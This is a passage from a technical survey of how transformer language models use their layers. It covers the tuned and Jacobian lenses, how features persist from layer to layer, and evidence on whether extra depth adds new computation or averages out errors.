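Even with a trained head, about half of the predictions at layer 27 differ from the final ones. Salfati let the model stop early whenever a head was at least 95 percent confident, which reduced computation by 6.4 percent but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6. The heads were often confident about wrong tokens.

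### Linear shortcuts and the tuned lens

A linear shortcut is a matrix that predicts the stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) recorded the stream at one random token from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and fitted one such matrix for every pair of layers by minimising the squared error. They compared each matrix with the identity map.

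In the 48-layer GPT-2, the matrices predicted later streams better than the identity map did throughout the model. When Yom Din and colleagues decoded the final streams predicted from early layers, the top token matched the model's own 28 to 45 percent of the time and was among the model's top ten 62 to 82 percent of the time. Up to layer 44, the matrices beat the identity map by more than 20 percentage points in how often the top token matched.

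The difference was even larger in BERT, where the identity map failed between most pairs of layers. BERT is post-norm, which may be one reason its layers share coordinates less well. A linear map can still recover much of what the change of coordinates hides. In a manual check of 50 sentences, 85.4 percent of the top five tokens at each layer fitted the context with the linear maps, compared with 52.8 percent without them.

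In the 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues alternated between running a few layers and using a linear map to jump over a few others. Some of these schemes predicted the final token better than running the same number of layers first and then jumping straight to the end.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens also fits one map per layer, but it matches the model's predictions instead of its final stream:

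$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ can correct for the drift in coordinates, and the constant vector $b_l$ can supply the average of the missing updates. Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity and adjusts both $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the unembedding stays fixed.

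In Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it had much less bias. The tuned lens's map for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest loss, which is direct evidence that neighbouring layers share coordinates. The loss was greater between layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78).

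Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens uses the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions that most affected the lens's prediction, then replaced the stream's component along each direction with its average and ran the rest of the model. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens therefore doesn't rely mainly on directions that have little effect on the model, although it may still combine directions differently than the model does.

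### Does an early prediction belong to the model or to the lens?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to argue that models first guess and then refine. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80 percent of these early guesses.

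These guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. If a stream contains little information about the next token, the lens does best by predicting common tokens, which it can do with its constant $b_l$ alone. This may also explain another of their findings, that function words reach the top of the lens's list earlier than nouns and verbs, since function words are more frequent.

Gupta and colleagues' evidence for the later layers is stronger because they also intervened on the model. They took the residual stream from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranks the permitted answers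 above all other tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

The main new method since 2025 comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose the Jacobian lens, which uses the model's response to small changes instead of fitting its predictions. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the stream changes the final stream at the same token and all later ones, then average over these tokens and a thousand texts:

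$$J_l = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

If later layers didn't respond to the change, $J_l$ for the same token would be the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens.

The difference between the Jacobian and a fitted map matters when two features occur together. Suppose that features $P$ and $Q$ always appear at the same tokens and that only $P$ affects the output. A map fitted to predictions can't distinguish them and may attribute half of the effect to each, whereas the Jacobian attributes none to $Q$.

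| Method | What replaces the remaining layers | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity map | No fitting |
| Linear shortcut | A matrix | Match the final stream |
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a constant | Match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | A matrix | Average the response to small changes |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens and the logit lens on Claude models. They used six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the model must identify the planet Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produces meaningless fragments in the first 58 percent of the model. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the depth onwards,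 with "Mars" lower in its list, if at all.

The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediate concepts in all six sets, and the tuned lens recovered fewer than the logit lens. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the final token at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the model. A lens that predicts the output better can therefore be worse at showing the steps that lead to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists this as a limitation of the tuned lens and adds that information decoded from a model may not affect its answer.

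Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and removing its constant made its predictions almost the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage at those depths thus came from the constant, a fixed guess that doesn't depend on the text. This supports the more sceptical reading of Gupta and colleagues' early guesses, although the two teams studied different models.

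None of the three lenses gave meaningful results in that first third, which could mean that the layers contain nothing in this form or that the lenses fail to read what is there. Even in the middle layers, the few vocabulary directions that stood out in the Jacobian lens accounted for at most 10 percent of the stream's variance, so most of what the stream carries doesn't appear as a short list of words.

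The method may not work equally well in every model. *J Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that, even in its best setting, the lens ranked the target tokens about 100 times lower than the logit lens did. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each text out of the average improved the median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. Massive activations at the start of a text may therefore have distorted the average Jacobian, as they distort other averages. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the method a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but notes that it reveals which concepts are present rather than how the model computes them.

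### Crediting the output to individual updates

The unrolled sum also makes it possible to ask how much each layer contributed to a prediction. Let $u$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens, with the gains of the final normalisation already included, and let $s$ be the root mean square of the final stream. The gap between the two logits is then

$$z_A - z_B = \frac{1}{s}\left(u \cdot h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} u \cdot f_l\right)$$

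Each term is the direct contribution of the embedding or of one layer, and together they account for the whole gap. (This is for RMS normalisation, and $s$ itself depends on all the updates, so the split is exact only for the $s$ of this particular run.)

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt objects that this sum reveals less than it seems to, because each update depends non-linearly on the earlier ones. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer doesn't simply change the final stream by $v$, because every later layer may then return a different update.

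A two-layer model shows the difference. For simplicity, it has no normalisation and its stream has only two entries, the first of which is the logit gap between A and B. The embedding is $(1, 0)$. The first layer adds $(1, 2)$. The second layer reads the second entry, $x$, and adds $3 \cdot \max(0, x - 1)$ to the first entry.

| | Embedding | First update | Second update | Final logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
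| Full model | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 5 |
| First update removed | (1, 0) | none | (0, 0) | 1 |
| First update halved | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Second update removed | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | none | 2 |

In the sum, the first layer contributes 1 of the 5 points, but removing its update lowers the gap by 4, because the second update disappears too. Removing the second update lowers the gap by 3. The two effects add up to 7, although the layers raised the gap by only 4 in total. Halving the first update lowers the gap by 3.5 rather than 2, so the effect isn't proportional to the size of the update either.

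Hewitt also points out that one can write a network without skip connections as the same kind of sum, by giving the last layer's output a coefficient of one and all earlier outputs a coefficient of zero. Additivity therefore doesn't prove that the logit lens works, or that adding a vector to the stream (steering) will have a predictable effect. Experiments have to show whether each method works. Hewitt suggests, though, that skip connections may make it easier for training to find functions for which such methods work.

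Despite this objection, the credits are useful because they show which layers added the evidence that the unembedding uses from the residual stream. In a network without skip connections, the sum would credit everything to the last layer. The credits do omit each layer's influence on other layers. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer changes later updates relatively little, so a layer's direct contribution should be closer to its total effect there than in the first half.

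### How far back must later layers read?

If the stream's length grows by 5 percent per layer, a vector that starts at 5 percent of that length will be only 1.2 percent of it after 30 layers. Later layers might then depend mostly on recent updates. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number $k$ for which a model works about as well when each layer can read only the outputs of the previous $k$ layers.

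In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the loss is nearly 9 with the shortest horizon and falls smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon gets longer. Perplexity falls from several thousand to 23. The loss falls fastest between horizons of 10 and 25, so the last few updates are far from enough to reach the normal loss. GPT-2 small showed no clear horizon, possibly because it has too few layers.

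The curve probably overstates how quickly old updates lose importance. With a horizon of 25, the first 25 or so layers still read everything before them, so the restriction affects only about half of the model. The loss would therefore fall as the horizon grows even if old and recent updates were equally important. A fairer test would apply each horizon only to the layers after a fixed depth, such as layer 20.

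Cutting off old outputs also removes massive activations and other constants. Some of the damage at short horizons may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information, as with removing whole layers.

A model with a short horizon could still do deep work, because if each layer could read only the one before it, every computation would have to pass through all the layers in turn. A circuit that leads straight from the embedding to the last layer requires a horizon as long as the model. Csordás and colleagues found that some layers depend directly on much earlier ones, which is also evidence against a very short horizon in Llama.

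### Which features persist from layer to layer?

Interpretability researchers often split the stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature, and many features activate on text about a recognisable subject. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so they have to match features between layers afterwards.

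Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer and 10 million tokens of text. They counted a feature as passed through if its activity correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of a feature in the next layer. A feature for panic and fear, for example, persisted through the first six layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did in the later layers.

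Some new features resembled logical combinations of old ones. For example, a feature for lamb was active almost only when the previous layer's features for sheep and for the word "Lamb" were both active. Features that disappeared didn't seem to remain in the part of the next layer's stream that its autoencoder failed to capture. Balcells and colleagues suggest that these features may have split or merged.

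*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of the features rather than their activity. The table gives the share of features with no close match in the next layer.

| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| First to second layer | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Second to third layer | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | under 5% |

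The break after the first layer is consistent with that layer's very large updates and with the current token fading from the logit lens there. After that layer, features seem far more stable than in Balcells and colleagues' results, but Cho and colleagues used a much looser criterion, accepting matches with a cosine as low as 0.3, or an angle of up to 73 degrees.

Gemma looks less stable on another of their measures. They compared the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary with those of the next layer, scoring alignment from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). After the first layer, alignment was above 0.9 in GPT-2 but only about 0.3 to 0.5 in Gemma. So almost every feature in Gemma's later layers has a loose match, even though the main directions of the dictionaries change considerably. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier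 work in which most features in the stream stayed relatively unchanged, but how many count as unchanged depends on the model and on how close a match has to be.

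## Do extra layers add new computation or only smaller steps?

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open base models and found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. Most of the evidence suggests that a deeper model does much the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps, and that part of the gain comes from averaging out errors. But models also contain circuits in which one layer uses what an earlier layer computed, and small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for longer problems.

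### Three accounts of many small updates

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three accounts of what a large number of layers might do:

- Composition: later layers use earlier results to compute something new. Asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, a model would first find Peru, and a later layer would use Peru to find the sol.
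- A smooth process: the layers together approximate one continuous transformation of the residual stream, and extra layers cut it into finer steps.
- Averaging: many layers attempt roughly the same correction, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel when the updates add up.

The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens as a model gets deeper.

| | Composition | Smooth process | Averaging |
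|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each update | Need not shrink | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Neighbouring updates | Can point anywhere | Nearly parallel | Weakly related |
| Extra layers | Add new stages | Refine the same path | Resemble existing layers |
| Easy inputs | May stop changing early | Change throughout | Change throughout |
| Loss that depth can remove, with $L$ layers | Depends on the task | About $1/L^3$ after full training | About $1/L$ |

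A model can also combine them. For example, its first and last layers may have special tasks while the many layers in between average.

### Layers as steps of a differential equation

A differential equation specifies how fast something changes at each moment. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a neural network $\varphi$ computes the rate of change:

$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \varphi(h(s), s), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

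Here $s$ is a continuous version of depth, and $h(1)$ is the output. Euler's method solves such an equation approximately. It computes the rate of change at the current point, moves a short distance in that direction, and repeats. With $L$ steps, each step is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{1}{L}\,\varphi(h_l, l/L)$$

This has the form of a layer with a skip connection, with the update divided by the number of layers.

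With a starting value of 1, the exact solution of $dh/ds = h$ at $s = 1$ is $e$, or about 2.718. One Euler step gives 2, ten give 2.594, and a hundred give 2.705. The extra steps reduce the error from 0.72 to 0.12 and then to 0.013, but every step performs the same operation, adding a fraction of the current value.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, examined when a residual network approximates an ordinary differential equation. The updates must be divided by the number of layers, and neighbouring layers must also compute nearly the same function. The more layers the network has, the more alike neighbouring layers must be.

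One of their examples has weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds the square of its weight divided by $L$. With 100 layers, every update is 0.01 and the total is 1. A continuous version that moves evenly from one weight to the next has to pass through zero, where the square is small, so its total is only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 stays the same at any depth, although all the updates are tiny. (Interpolating between the layers' outputs instead of their weights would close the gap here, so the answer also depends on which continuous model one compares with.)

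If each layer moves the stream in a direction unrelated to the previous one, as in a random walk, the path stays jagged however short the steps are. Small updates therefore show only that the stream moves slowly, and we would also need to find that neighbouring updates are similar to conclude that it moves smoothly.

If weights vary smoothly from layer to layer at the start, training can preserve that smoothness. Sander and colleagues proved this for networks with linear layers, provided the initial loss is small and neighbouring layers start with nearly equal weights. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks Towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to non-linear layers. Its proof requires that each layer's update is divided by the network's depth, that the initial weights vary smoothly across layers, and that the activation function (the non-linear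 function inside each layer) is smooth. For unlimited training time, the proof also requires the network's width to grow with the number of training examples.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset, and used plots to judge whether the weights still varied smoothly with depth.

| Activation function | Initial weights | Smooth after training? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
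| GELU (smooth) | Same in every layer | Yes | 79.9% |
| GELU (smooth) | Independent | No | 85.7% |
| ReLU (has a kink at zero) | Same in every layer | No | 88.1% |
| ReLU (has a kink at zero) | Independent | No | 88.4% |

The only non-linear network that behaved like a differential equation was also the least accurate. Trained networks evidently do not need this smooth behavior to be accurate, and may be more accurate without it.

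Ordinary language models don't start out smooth, because their layers begin with independent random weights, and training doesn't seem to make them smooth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the angle between the updates of neighbouring layers in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models. The angle was typically large, whereas steps along a smooth path would point in nearly the same direction.

### Residual networks as many short paths

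The averaging account goes back to research on image networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out what happens when one residual block follows another:

$$h_2 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big)$$

Information can pass through $f_0$, $f_1$, both or neither, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so a network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$. More than 95 percent of them go through 19 to 35 blocks.

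Veit and colleagues tested this picture on a 54-block network trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference, while deleting any layer of a network without skip connections reduced that network to guessing. When they deleted or reordered more blocks, the error rose gradually, as it does when one removes models from an ensemble that votes on the answer. They also found that most of the gradient reaching the first layer came along paths through only about 5 to 17 blocks.

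The gradient result shows which paths train the early layers, but it does not show that longer paths are unimportant for the output. A more direct test is to replace depth with parallel functions within each block. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports an error of 6.42 percent on CIFAR-10 for a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. Two standard 110-layer networks with the same number of weights had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 percent. With only eight layers and 23 parallel functions, the error rose to 7.37 percent, so parallel functions could replace most of the depth but not all of it.

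A related idea from the same period is iterative inference, in which each block improves an existing estimate instead of computing a new kind of feature. Unlike in averaging, each step depends on the previous one, because a block has to read the current estimate to correct it. But later blocks don't have to do anything more complex than earlier ones.

The path picture is not exact, because a non-linear block that receives a sum does not return the sum of its separate responses. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give a precise version. If every layer's function $F_i$ is multiplied by a small number $\lambda$, the final stream is

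$$h_L = h_0 + \lambda \sum_i F_i(h_0) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(h_0)\,F_i(h_0) + \dots$$

The first sum treats every layer as if it read the original input. In the second sum, $F_j'$ is the Jacobian of layer $j$, so each term describes how layer $i$'s output changes layer $j$'s output.

The second sum can still matter when updates are small. Each pair's weight, $\lambda^2$, is much smaller than a single layer's weight, $\lambda$, but there are many more pairs than layers. With $\lambda = 1/L$, the $L$ single-layer terms have a total weight of 1, and the total weight of the $L(L-1)/2$ pairs approaches 1/2 as the network gets deeper.

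The Euler example, in which each $F_i$ returns its input, shows this numerically. With ten steps, the starting value contributes 1, single layers together contribute 1, pairs 0.45, triples 0.12 and longer paths about 0.02, for a total of 2.594. Nearly a quarter of the result comes from layers acting on other layers' outputs, and adding more layers does not reduce this share. In a real network, the terms could partly cancel or reinforce one another. Still, a network whose updates are all tiny can depend heavily on interactions between layers.

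### Loss falls roughly as one over depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues first measured the angle by which each layer turns the stream, using about two million tokens of web text. For 99.6 percent of tokens in the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by almost 90 degrees, while most of the layers between them turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to one another. The streams of the remaining tokens hardly changed in the middle layers. These were mostly the first tokens of documents, where massive activations keep the stream nearly fixed, rather than easy tokens that needed no further computation. Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

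They conclude that most layers do not work by composition. The evidence for this is indirect, because a layer can turn every token's stream by a similar angle and still write something different from the layer before. Some shrinking of the relative updates is also expected in any pre-norm model. With random weights, doubling the depth lowers their average size by about 30 percent, compared with the 50 percent that the Pythia result implies.

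Next, they asked how the loss depends on depth. They assumed that width, depth and training data each add a separate term:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{m^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{D^{\gamma}} + E$$

Here $m$ is the width of the stream, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that would remain in an unlimited model. The other letters are fitted constants. The data came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments, which trained many language models of different sizes. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues left out the 40 results with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, and fitted the formula to the other 203.

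The exponent for depth was $\beta = 1.2 \pm 0.3$, and the formula's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.4 percent on average. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. If this part is 0.10 with 40 layers, it is 0.05 with 80 and 0.025 with 160, so each doubling lowers the loss by half as much as the previous one.

The exponent for width was also close to 1. Since the number of weights is roughly proportional to $m^2 L$, the best way to add weights is then to increase width and depth in proportion. Both terms should then fall as the number of weights to the power −1/3. The original Chinchilla analysis found an exponent of 0.34 for model size.

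The depth exponent is less certain than this agreement might suggest, because width and depth rise together in the Chinchilla models, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the fit on resampled data, they got an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The ±0.3 range from the main fit is much wider and safer to rely on. It rules out an exponent of 3 but not composition, which doesn't predict any particular exponent.

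### Why averaging would produce this curve

If $L$ layers each estimate the same correction, with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the average of their estimates has error variance $\sigma^2/L$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the excess loss also falls as $1/L$.

Layers can be averaging even when their updates look almost unrelated. Suppose every update has a part of length 1 that all layers share and a part of length 3 that is independent of the others. Any two updates then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. But over 80 layers the shared parts add up to a length of 80, while the independent parts partly cancel and reach only about 27.

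Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues used toy networks to see what the smooth and averaging accounts each look like when it is known which one applies. They trained "student" networks of 6 to 48 layers to match the output probabilities of 128-layer "teacher" networks with random weights. Some teachers had the same weights in every layer, so the stream followed a smooth path. Others had independent weights in each layer, so the stream moved like a random walk.

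When the teacher was smooth, the students' loss fell roughly as $1/L$ early in training and close to $1/L^3$ once training had converged. When the teacher's layers were independent, the exponent stayed close to 1. These students also resembled language models in that their layers made updates of similar size, the updates were smaller in deeper students, and neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles.

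The exponent alone is not enough to distinguish the two accounts, because students of a smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 if they had not finished training, especially when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked, as next-token predictions often are. The angles between neighbouring updates are stronger evidence against a smooth process. Neither kind of teacher was designed to require distinct steps of reasoning, so the toy networks don't show what composition would look like.

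### Averaging and non-linear attention

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (October 2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for why layers come to behave alike, based on the softmax function, which lets attention concentrate on a few tokens. They gave small transformers a list of labeled inputs, followed by a new input. The correct answer was the average label of the two examples most similar to the new input.

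Models with linear attention, which uses the products of queries and keys directly as weights, stopped improving after one or two layers because they could not ignore irrelevant examples. Models with softmax attention kept improving with more layers, and the gap between their loss and a fixed floor shrank roughly as $1/L$. This held for every input distribution that Peng and colleagues tested. They suggest that each layer concentrates on the relevant examples in a slightly different way, so combining layers reduces the error.

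In their basic model, the prediction is an average of one prediction per layer, and its loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

$A$ is the average squared error of a single layer, and $C$ is the average product of the errors of two different layers. If $A = 5$ and $C = 1$, the loss is 5 with one layer, 3 with two and 1.5 with eight, but it never falls below 1, because averaging can't remove an error that all layers share.

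Peng and colleagues point out that the formula implies the loss falls as $1/L$ only if $A$ and $C$ settle at constant values as the model gets deeper, which they did in the experiments. The basic model also averages by design, because every layer reads the same unchanged examples and its output is divided by $L$. They saw a similar curve when they let layers read a stream that earlier layers had changed, but they caution that full language models may work differently. When the answer was the label of the closest example, one softmax layer solved the task, so extra layers had nothing to average.

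### Mapping a small model onto a larger one

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's, and measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true stream.

Each layer of the smaller model best matched a layer at about the same relative depth in the larger one, so layer 14 of 28 would correspond to about layer 24 of 48. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is probably a stretched version of the smaller one. If the larger model had first done everything the smaller one does and then used its extra layers for something new, layer 14 of the small model should have matched layer 14 of the large one best, and the large model's last layers should have been hard to predict.

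This is good evidence that a deeper model isn't a shallower one with new stages at the end, but it is weaker evidence against new computation in general. Every language model starts with the current token and ends with a prediction of the next one. If the stream changes gradually between these two points, layers at the same relative depth in two models will tend to match, even when the deeper model does additional computation.

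The error measure can also miss newly computed features. Suppose both models store two independent features $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and only the larger model computes their product $ab$. No linear map can predict $ab$ from $a$ and $b$, because it is uncorrelated with both. But if $ab$ accounts for 1 percent of the squared length of the larger model's stream, a map that predicts everything else perfectly has a relative error of only 0.1. The part of the stream that all tokens share makes the error look even smaller.

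A match can arise even when the two models use different methods. A small model might guess a result from a rule of thumb while a larger one works it out, and their streams would agree wherever the rule of thumb is right. Testing the maps on problems that only the larger model solves would be more revealing. The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Training the maps took 80 GPU-days, and Csordás and colleagues say the result needs checking on other models, including deeper ones.

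### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves problems by composition, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the depth score that Kapl and colleagues later used to compare training methods. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ at earlier tokens on what the model computes at later ones, the score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

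In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10, or 2. If all four layers had the same effect, it would be 2.5.

They computed the score for MATH competition problems, grouped by difficulty, and for MQuAKE questions, which require a known number of linked facts. They used 20 random examples per level. In both Llama and Qwen 3 models, the score did not increase with difficulty or with the number of facts.

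Another test replaced one token's stream at one layer with an average stream that contained no information about the problem. If the answer stays the same, the later layers don't need anything more from that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama needed all the tokens until about the middle of the model and hardly any afterwards. A model that worked through the calculation step by step would still need the numbers for later steps in later layers. The result for a question that combined two facts was less clear.

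Hu and colleagues likewise found that effective depth was about the same for everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics.

The scores could be flat for two reasons other than a lack of composition. The written solution to a hard problem can consist of many easy tokens, so the average token may need no more depth than in an easy problem. The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out cases where late layers combine two facts at the token where the answer appears.

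Curth and colleagues avoided the first problem by using family stories with a one-word answer, such as "grandson". They varied the number of relations in each story from two to ten and applied the logit lens at each layer. In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same depth for all stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, it emerged several layers earlier for stories with few relations than for stories with many.

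Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and copied individual residual stream vectors from the original run into the changed one. If copying a vector restores the original answer, that vector carries the information about the relation. With longer chains, models generally began combining information across tokens in earlier layers, and so used more layers to do it. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited. The evidence was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they fine-tuned on the task, especially without trying to preserve general language ability.

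Gupta and colleagues also argue that the model finishes the easier parts of a task first, such as narrowing a multiple-choice answer down to the permitted letters. This shows an order of processing within a task, but not that the model uses more layers for harder questions.

### Models trained from scratch on arithmetic

Csordás and colleagues then asked whether the architecture or the training makes models use a fixed amount of depth. They trained small models on arithmetic problems, comparing standard transformers with MoEUT (mixture-of-experts universal transformer), which reuses the same weights at different depths. A standard transformer that learns to multiply in layer 10 has to learn it again to multiply in layer 20, whereas a model with shared weights can use the same mechanism at either depth.

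They trained two versions of each architecture. One learned to predict both the question and the answer, as language models normally do. The other learned to predict only the answer, because the numbers in a question are unpredictable, and modelling this uncertainty might take up layers.

All four models used more depth for longer calculations, which is the clearest sign of composition in these experiments. The standard transformer used more of its layers when it learned only the answers. MoEUT used many of its layers even when it also learned the questions. The table shows accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

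| | Learned questions and answers | Learned answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT did much better than the standard transformer when it learned only the answers, but worse when it learned both. Using more layers therefore did not guarantee better results on long problems. The evidence on depth is also limited, since Csordás and colleagues judged it by eye from four examples.

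Fine-tuning an existing model had less effect. After Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, its later layers seemed to matter more for later tokens. But on individual problems, the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. A fixed use of depth may therefore be hard to undo after pretraining, although Curth and colleagues' fine-tuned models suggest this depends on the model and the task.

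### Circuits that need several layers

Some computations in language models can't be explained by averaging because a later layer needs a specific result from an earlier one. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill", each word is one token, and "Ada" appears again later:

1. At "Quill", an attention head in an early layer writes into the stream that the previous token was "Ada".
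2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer searches for a token whose stream says that "Ada" came before it.
3. It finds "Quill" and copies it, which raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

Where the later head attends depends on the earlier head's output, so two copies of the same layer running in parallel could not do this. The strong links that Csordás and colleagues found between particular pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B look like mechanisms of this kind.

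Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited by Csordás and colleagues, traced many other circuits across the layers of a language model, including those for addition and two-step questions. The Jacobian lens results on Claude models are consistent with this, since the intermediate concept "Mars" became readable at an earlier layer than the answer "red".

Csordás and colleagues accept that such mechanisms exist but consider them a limited form of composition. They know of no evidence that a model can use one high-level mechanism flexibly, sometimes giving its result as the answer and sometimes passing it to another high-level mechanism. The Mars example comes close, because the planet's identity could be the answer to a different question. But the lens shows only that the concept is present. Showing that later layers use it would require changing the concept and seeing the answer change.

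Averaging and composition can also coexist. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, then restored one stream vector at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later one that seemed to extract the city.

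Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that the layers within such a group average their errors, while the groups build on one another. Suppose a model needs ten functions and has 80 layers, eight for each function. Doubling the depth gives each function 16 layers and halves the part of its error that averaging can remove. The loss would then fall as $1/L$ even though the model works in ten successive stages. We can therefore use an exponent near 1 as evidence about what additional layers do, but not about whether the existing layers build on one another.

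### One forward pass and many tokens

All these results concern a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token it generates becomes input for the next pass, so early layers can build on what late layers computed in earlier passes. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle run 80,000 layer steps in sequence, as long as the tokens carry the intermediate results from one pass to the next.

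This may be why models can solve long problems without using more layers for each token. Hu and colleagues compared models trained to write long chains of thought with their base models and found no significant difference in the share of layers used. The trained models seem to reason better because they run more forward passes.

Csordás and colleagues note that writing an intermediate result as text can remove noise, and that training can correct the written steps directly. But a token holds much less information than a stream vector, and models learn to write out mainly the steps that appear in their training data. Scientific papers, for example, rarely show their arithmetic. For any step it doesn't write down, a model still depends on what its layers can do in one pass.

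## Can one count how many layers a model effectively uses?

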